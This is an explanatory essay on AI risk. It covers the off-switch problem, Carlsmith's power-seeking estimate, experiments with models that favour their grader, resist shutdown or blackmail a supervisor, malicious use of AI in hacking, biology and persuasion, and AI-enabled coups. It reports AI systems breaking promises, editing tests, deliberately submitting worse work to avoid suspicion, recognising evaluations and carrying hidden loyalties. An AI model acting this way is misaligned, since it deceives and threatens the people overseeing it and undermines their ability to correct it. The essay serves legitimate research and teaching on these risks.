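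Soares and colleagues showed why this is awkward for a system that maximises expected value. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 points. If the system leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. The system can lower this chance to 10% by blocking the button, or raise it to 90% by trying to get it pressed. Its choice depends on how many points its designers assign to being shut down.

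| Points for being shut down | Expected points if it blocks the button | If it leaves the button alone | If it gets the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

If shutdown is worth less to the system than continuing its task, the system does best by blocking the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth more, the system has an incentive to get people to press the button and might frighten them into doing so. Both incentives disappear only when the two values are exactly equal, but the value of continuing changes with every new situation. Soares and colleagues considered a correction that would automatically keep the values equal. The system would then gain nothing by interfering with the button, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken one, which fails their requirement that a corrigible system should tend to repair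 its safety measures.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version in 2024. It requires only that the agent's preferences satisfy six conditions, not that the agent earns points. Most of the conditions are standard, such as transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under these conditions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it expects to do better when nobody presses it, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it expects to do worse when nobody does.

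Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would much rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to carry on, yet prefer to stop once asked. Thornley's proof also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. The result might not apply to an agent that objected to tampering as such.

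So the theorem does not rule out a safe off switch. Designers can use it to identify preferences to avoid, but they still have to instil better ones. The dog example also covers only part of what they need. A dog that always drops things on command may learn to eat them where its owner can't see, and a corrigible AI must neither ignore a shutdown request nor avoid receiving one. Thorstad adds that the technical solutions researchers have proposed carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is.

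The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs to build a single agent of this kind. His 2019 report described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems do bounded tasks, such as translating documents, designing chips or planning deliveries, and stop when they finish. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including research to improve AI. But no single system would have a goal for the world at large, so people could turn any of them off without it resisting.

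Drexler's account shows that AI can be highly capable without being a single ambitious agent. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a customer with fifty services will want another system to coordinate them, and that coordinator begins to look like an agent. Separate services may also be copies of the same model and share its flaws. Carlsmith's argument allows for this, since it concerns the combined effect of many systems seeking power, even if none dominates the rest.

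### A six-step estimate from 2021

Carlsmith turned the argument into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the last column gives the chance that every claim so far is true.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
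| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI that would not seek power in unintended ways than AI that would but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
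| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was the roughly 5% that Carlsmith published in April 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

The first step concerns timing. Anyone persuaded by the forecasts of AGI within a few years should set its probability close to 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9% if nothing else changes. Someone who thought there was only a 30% chance of such AI by 2070 would arrive at 2.4%. Timing matters, but it can't make the total large, since even certainty about the first two steps gives only 9.9%. Carlsmith's later figure was higher than this, so at least one of Carlsmith's probabilities for misalignment and its consequences must also have risen.

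Changing one number at a time can mislead, however, because an early date also affects the other steps by leaving researchers less time to learn how to make AI safe. If the first step is certain and the shorter time raises the third from 40% to 60%, the total is 11.9%, more than double the original.

Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", and its decimals are not measurements. Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the final probability, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each give only 53%. The exercise still helps show where two people disagree. Here, most of the important disagreement is about whether training will produce systems that seek power, and whether anyone could stop them.

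### Models that side with the grader

In 2021, nearly all the evidence on these questions came from arguments and small systems. Researchers can now test models that companies have trained at full scale. The most informative experiment on training so far is by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They tested whether a model was doing what people intended or only what its grader rewarded.

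If they had told the model what the grader liked, it might have recognised the test and acted accordingly, so they changed its beliefs instead. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of the model on them. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader likes, the grader's preferences must be outweighing the leadership's. They measured the difference in how often the two copies used a given style.

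The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting wishes. In an early version, they described only one authority's wishes, and the models guessed the other's. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law favored a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style.

The team applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones against each of the other three, though the increase was clear on some tests and mixed on others. The versions differed much less when the conflict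 did not involve the grader, which suggests that training had made the model more attentive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

Because quotation marks are harmless, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions. In one transcript that the team singled out as striking, the model described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and carried it out.

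The documents did not teach the late version to lie, since its 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of them. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The late version could be honest, but mostly when it expected honesty to be rewarded, which is a poor basis for trusting it where nobody is grading.

The versions of o3 in this study all came from one training run and lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. Most of the tasks were short. The result also may not carry over to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that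 the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The Olmo result is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

Other results support the same conclusion as the o3 study. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a setting where they learned to cheat at programming tasks by editing the tests. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models, one shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without the training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the same tendency in leading companies' models after 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once obtained a task's correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse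 solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of why training would push models this way. In each training task, an AI can learn either a trick that works only for that task or a general habit of working out what the grader wants. A trick for sorting lists doesn't help with a legal question, but the general habit helps with both. As the number of different tasks grows, the AI practises the habit more, and the habit can come to dominate even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more variety this takes. This prediction is uncomfortable because variety is also the standard remedy for an agent that has learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The mathematical model assumes that the general habit gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the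 tricks do. If particular tricks are easier to learn, the conclusion may not follow.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, an Apollo Research paper that offers a way to test arguments of this kind. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework aims to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

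### Models that resist shutdown

Experiments on shutdown test the last premise more directly. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a short command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

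An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with a clearer instruction that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Critics think the setting explains much of this resistance to shutdown. The models had orders to finish a task and no reason to believe that anything bad would happen if they did. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained that they could allow the shutdown by carrying on to the next problem. The models also complied when they learned that people wanted to replace them with a more capable system, which should have made an AI that valued its own survival resist harder.

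Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will avoid shutdown because shutdown gets in the way of its task, and this fairly describes what the models did. The critics argue persuasively that the models weren't seeking survival for its own sake, but the theory doesn't require that. The experiments suggest that the tendency to avoid shutdown was weak in most of these systems, since clear instructions overcame it. Thorstad also points out that no model in the study could have caused serious harm, so the results are little evidence of what a system would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

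In another experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An obvious objection is that an AI in a real office would seldom face a threat and a deadline while also knowing a secret it could use as leverage. The model might also have recognised the scenario as fiction and acted as a character in a thriller would.

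Lynch and colleagues checked this by asking the model to first consider whether the scenario was real. The model resorted to blackmail in about 55% of cases when it said the scenario was real, and in about 7% when it said the scenario was a test. A model that was only acting out a story would be expected to blackmail more often when it said the scenario was a test. A contrived setting can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

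Models' ability to recognize tests is a growing problem for alignment evaluations. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the danger would arise only if some AI systems knew whether they were in training or in use. By 2026, OpenAI was reporting that models' awareness of being tested had influenced the results of such evaluations. When Højmark and colleagues openly presented GPT-5.5 with a conflict between a grader and a user, the model took it for a test and wrote the code the user would want.

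### From cheating to takeover

A model that breaks a promise in order to pass a test is misaligned, but it is far from planning to seize power. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a co-author of the o3 study, doubts that incidents so far come from models with coherent long-term schemes. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen says current models mostly seek reward and the approval of graders. The models that broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026 were also pursuing their immediate tasks. A takeover would require a system that kept some aim across many tasks, hid it from its developers and could defeat the people who tried to stop it. None of these experiments has found all three together.

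Whether reward-seeking could develop into something like this depends partly on why a model seeks reward. Some models may treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, while others may seek it because a good score protects them from modification and so preserves a different goal. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish the two, since both kinds of model follow the grader while the grader is watching. They would behave differently once oversight ended. A model that sought only approval would have no grader to follow, so its behaviour would be hard to predict, whereas a model with a goal of its own would no longer have any reason to hide it.

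Schoen sees the same difficulty in longer training. A model with a real long-term objective could look exactly like one gaming a test, and companies are starting to train models on much longer tasks, where such an objective would be more useful. Apollo Research used to concentrate on testing whether existing models scheme. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it now mainly studies how trends such as longer training tasks and greater awareness of being tested shape a model's behaviour, because tests on today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

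## Malicious use: how people could cause catastrophe with AI

Malicious use means that a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally, whether or not the AI has dangerous aims of its own. A gang that uses AI to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom intends harm even if it only wants money, because its threat works only if losing the records would hurt. A hospital that misses a hundred tumours because it installed diagnostic software without testing it is negligent, not malicious. A social media company whose AI keeps teenagers scrolling until 3 a.m. may harm them legally, but this isn't malicious use either, because its business would run just as well if the lost sleep had no effect on them. The definition also excludes the AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, since no person intended the break-ins.

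The law is a poor guide to what counts as malicious, because a government that uses AI to find and arrest its critics may be obeying laws it wrote for that purpose. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, judge by intention instead. Their definition covers any practice that aims to compromise "the security of individuals, groups, or a society", including what this government does. They admit that the definition is loose, and each side in a war would probably apply it only to the other side's actions.

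### What researchers expected in 2018

The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Beard, who later co-wrote the chapter on the three waves of existential risk research. The report covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and left out mass unemployment and races between developers.

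The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looks like. Fraudulent email illustrates the first effect. A message that pretends to come from a bank costs almost nothing to send to a million people, but nearly all of them delete it. A message that names your colleague and the conference you both attended last week works much better, but somebody has to spend an afternoon on the research. If software does the research, more criminals can send the better message, and they can send it to people who previously weren't worth the effort.

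The new attacks would include some that no human team could carry out, such as steering every drone in a large swarm at once. Attackers could also exploit weaknesses in AI systems, for example by altering a stop sign so slightly that a person would still recognise it but a self-driving car might not. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks in general to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. AI might also make violence psychologically easier, because someone who uses a machine to commit murder doesn't have to look at the victim.

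"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts these dangers into digital, physical and political security and illustrates each with a short fictional story. In the story about physical security, a cleaning robot follows a finance ministry's own robots in from the car park, cleans the corridors alongside them, and explodes when it recognises the minister.

Of the forecasts that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018, those about digital attacks have held up best. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The first documented large espionage campaign run mainly by AI came in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed seven kinds of misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations and work on conventional weapons. The weapons work still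 falls short of the physical attack that Brundage and colleagues imagined, in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb. They also worried about propaganda tailored to each voter, but later experiments found that tailoring adds very little to its persuasive effect.

### From intent to harm

A malicious user has to get several things right, and each gives somebody a chance to intervene. The table uses the example of the gang that attacks the hospital.

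| Link in the chain | In the hospital attack | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | A gang that will endanger patients for money | Policing, and the fear of getting caught |
| A capability the actor lacks | Nobody in the gang can write the software for the attack | Models that developers have not trained in the skill |
| Access to a model | The gang opens an account with a model that can write it | Refusals, filters, bans and restricted releases |
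| A vulnerable target | The hospital has not updated its systems for two years | Updates and better software |
| A failed defence | No alarm sounds, and there are no spare copies of the records | Monitoring and offline backups |

The second link matters because AI adds little if the gang already has a good programmer. Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from AI "uplift", and usually measure it against what the same person could do with an internet search.

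Developers can limit misuse mainly by controlling access. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check conversations for signs of misuse, and close the accounts of people they catch. These safeguards don't always work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological training a set of sensitive problems and access to several leading models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

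When developers release an open-weight model, they publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and lose most of their influence over how it is used. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't watch what they do with it, close their accounts or take the model back. A user with some skill can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The remaining protection has to come from the police and the target's own defences.

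People with modest resources can also make an open model better at a particular harmful task. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a small open-weight model from Meta's Llama family write at least twelve replies at each turn of a political conversation. A second model then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect on people's opinions from about 6 percentage points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

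A developer may still argue that releasing a model does little harm if people can already get something similar. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned a dangerous biological project with help from either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. This kind of comparison is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one, the danger can rise a little each time without any one release appearing to add much.

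### Hacking with AI, and defending with it

The September 2025 campaign used Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) reports that AI carried out up to 90% of the intrusion work. The attackers targeted government agencies, banks, large technology companies and chemical manufacturers. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that they got into a small number of these targets.

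Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was describing people in such operations as overseers who often left the hands-on work to AI. One Russian-aligned campaign targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, Chinese undergraduates had set up what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry", a workshop for tools that break into software. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

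This is roughly what Brundage and colleagues predicted, but the evidence comes from one company's account of the customers it caught. The 90% figure measures how much of the work AI did, and people may still have made the most important decisions. The disclosures also complicate the forecast that AI would make attacks harder to trace. Anthropic could describe these operations in such detail because attackers who use a company's hosted model leave it a record of every request. Published cases probably under-represent attackers who use open-weight models, since they leave no such record.

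In April 2026 Anthropic went further than bans and filters by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use.

Sceptics suspected that the cyber capabilities of the AI model Mythos Preview were exaggerated, so the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). An attacker needs to find a weakness in a program and then build an "exploit" that takes advantage of it, and the review treats these as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

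The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have been better at finding flaws, or the organisations may have spent far more on looking for them. In curl, a widely used piece of code that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, which supports the second explanation. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

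The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step attacks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement. The journalist Tom Quinn points out that the institute could not tell whether the model could do meaningful damage to a well-defended system. People in the security business were calmer than governments. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model was a real technical advance but that nobody yet knew how it would perform in the field. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that much depends on skilled people directing such models well.

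Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, but defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code first, with large budgets, and repairing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Epoch AI's readers, in effect, that it had done a year's worth of test break-ins in three weeks with the new models. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and while a bank may do so the same evening, the hospital in the example is still two years behind on updates.

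Brundage and colleagues foresaw this unevenness in 2018, expecting governments and large corporations to get good defences first, which would make the most destructive attacks the least likely. Small companies, poorer states and individuals would remain exposed. A staged release such as Project Glasswing gives defenders time to make repairs, but only until other developers catch up. So AI probably helps well-funded defenders more than their attackers, at least for a while, but helps attackers more when their targets are slow to update.

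### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A virus spreads from person to person, so biology is the most plausible way for a single malicious group to cause deaths worldwide. AI systems already have extensive biological knowledge. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on practical questions in their own specialities, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents match or beat human experts at biological tasks done on a computer.

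Laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also ask the leading models of the day, with the safety filters switched off.

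Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

This result is weak evidence, because so few people succeeded that the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

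The difference was much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices, who were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

These results suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked, but little of the manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar contrast between digital analysis and physical work. A real attack would be harder than the laboratory trial in some ways, because the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain any materials secretly. But the trial also understates the danger in some ways, since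 a real group might include a trained biologist, take longer than eight weeks and use the much stronger models of late 2026. The review also describes a demonstration in which newer models gave accurate guidance through a sensitive laboratory procedure. It also covers AI systems that plan and run experiments on automated equipment.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people behind the trial, recommends running such trials about every six months and starting to study how much AI helps experts. The effect on experts may matter more, because if AI can't yet turn a beginner into a virologist, the more likely danger is that it makes a competent biologist faster or fills gaps in a small team's knowledge.

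### Persuasion without an audience

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about topics such as baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. A company or government that wanted to change people's minds would presumably be subtler. Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to it.

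The largest of these experiments are the ones by Hackenburg and colleagues that included the small Llama model. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models for an average of about nine minutes. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 16 percentage points, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

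Special training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did. A model ten times larger would be about 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Having information about the person added less than one point. Models were more persuasive when they made many factual claims, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of including as many facts as possible.

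AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign one of eight real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect came from people who already sympathised with the cause, and the approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Someone planning unrest may gain more by stirring up supporters than by converting opponents.

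All these people, however, had been paid to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed to a political conversation. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.

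Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points. The main obstacle to stealth persuasion was that people rarely talked about anything that gave the chatbot a chance to bring up the policy. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the policy mentioned. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw a mention of the policy.

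The margin of error on that one-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to swing a close election. The experiment also let people choose their subjects, whereas a government that controls both the news and the chatbots could raise a subject like the economy itself. Even so, covert persuasion by chatbot looks like a weak way to seize power on its own, and it seems more useful to someone who already has people's attention.

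### From mass harm to existential catastrophe

None of this evidence describes anything close to the end of humanity. The best-known argument that malicious use could go that far is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

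Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large factories, so only states have built them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear explosion out of ordinary materials. Nobody could have undone the discovery. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, a few people would not have, and they would have kept destroying cities until somebody found a way to stop them.

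The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. As Hanson (2018) summarises the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the police currently have a limited ability to prevent crimes, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any outcome will appeal to somebody. AI would fit the hypothesis if it gave a great many people a destructive skill that only a few specialists have now.

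Some made-up numbers show why the argument has force. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if they could, which is 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any given year, the risk is about 0.8% a year but about 55% over a century. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the risk over a century would be above 99.9%.

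The first objection is that very few people want everyone dead. Most terrorists want a state, a revolution or revenge on a particular enemy, and extinction would defeat these purposes too. The arithmetic shows that this rarity reduces the risk but does not rule out a catastrophe, because a few people are enough if the method is easy. The arithmetic also assumes that the 800 are equally able and independent of one another. This overestimates most of them, because a person would have to be patient, organised and good at keeping secrets as well as want the end of the world.

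Even a group with all these advantages can fail at the practical work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an apocalyptic creed, plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed, though its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the AI of 2025 would not have helped beginners much with such work. For now, this is the strongest reason to think that a catastrophe of this kind is not close. It is uncertain how long it will remain true, particularly if automated laboratories start doing the physical steps on request.

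The made-up numbers leave out how AI helps defenders. If it helps people detect outbreaks early and design vaccines in weeks, each attacker's chance of success may fall even as attackers become more capable. Hanson doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for individuals at all. But defences take longer to spread than knowledge does. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, but vaccinating 8 billion people takes much longer.

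The devastation that Bostrom describes also need not be an existential catastrophe. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the 2019 paper, defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Losing 15% of people would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, worse than any event in history, but humanity could still recover. Even a pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. To be existential, a malicious attack would have to kill even the most isolated communities on Earth or leave survivors who could never rebuild. An engineered disease might conceivably do either, but neither the vulnerable world hypothesis nor the evidence on what AI can do shows that it would.

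Bostrom's remedy has its own dangers. To reliably stop everyone who wants to cause a catastrophe, the world would need far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Whoever ran that system could watch everyone on Earth. Hanson warns against relying too heavily on such a system.

### Coups with an AI workforce

Seizing power is a more plausible route from malicious use to existential catastrophe than terrorism is. A malicious user who wants to rule the world has no reason to kill everyone, but could still cause an existential catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny counts as one.

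Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could stage a coup, even in an established democracy, if it had AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They argue that the people most likely to attempt this are insiders, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

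Their reasoning starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take control of the Soviet Union gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A head of state would not have this problem if AI systems loyal only to him or her flew the drones and ran the ministries, because those systems would have no families to influence them.

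The loyalty might also be secret. A developer could train a system to serve the public in every test and ordinary task, but to side with the developer when it mattered. If an army then adopted the system, the developer could have much of what it needed for a coup before anyone knew. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to build up their power for months before their rivals understood what was happening.

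A regime of this kind might last. Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, the guards changed sides, the people rose up or a foreign army invaded. AI guards that were truly loyal would not age or change sides, and they could put down revolts and keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. Foreign invasion is harder to rule out, because a coup in one country would leave the others free, some of them with nuclear weapons and advanced AI of their own. The coup would therefore become an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers could turn their lead into lasting control of the whole world.

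The scenario also depends on considerable progress on the control problem, because a plotter who hands an army to AI must be sure that it will hand power back. If the AI is misaligned, the human coup becomes an AI takeover, and the plotter will already have removed the human soldiers and officials who might have stopped it. Better methods of control therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make a human coup more practical, unless somebody also limits what the owners of an obedient AI can order it to do.

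No experiment has tested this argument as a whole, and it requires AI more capable than any in the studies of hacking and persuasion. The risk is "medium-term" only in the sense that people remain in charge. But the argument has fewer weak points than the one about terrorists, because the insiders already have access to the models, many people have wanted to rule, and nobody has to learn to grow cells.

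Preventing a coup also calls for a different response from preventing terrorism. The obvious way to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists is to let very few people use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their most advanced systems with several independent parties, because a coup plotter needs exclusive access. Publishing the weights would end exclusive access, but would also give terrorists a copy. A compromise is to let a limited number of institutions use the most capable systems and check on one another. Davidson and colleagues add that companies should search their models for secret loyalties, and that governments should buy AI for critical work from several unconnected suppliers, so that a single hidden loyalty could not affect every ministry and military unit.

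## Structural risk, and the limits of sorting risks by cause

Some AI disasters involve neither a person who intends harm, such as a coup plotter, nor a system with the wrong goals. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched off that brake because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

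In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use the crash to argue that people who study AI risk should pay more attention to such pressures. Their article introduced the idea of structural risk from AI.

### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

Most writers at the time divided the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the division useful but thought it drew attention to the last step before the harm. People ask for more careful engineers after an accident and want the police to catch the criminal after a crime, but either response may leave in place whatever made the harm likely.

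One way to look for a structural cause is to ask whether the danger would have been much the same if one person had behaved better. If so, that person was not the main problem. One skier may set off an avalanche, but on a steep enough slope another skier will soon come along, so it is more useful to make the slope safer.

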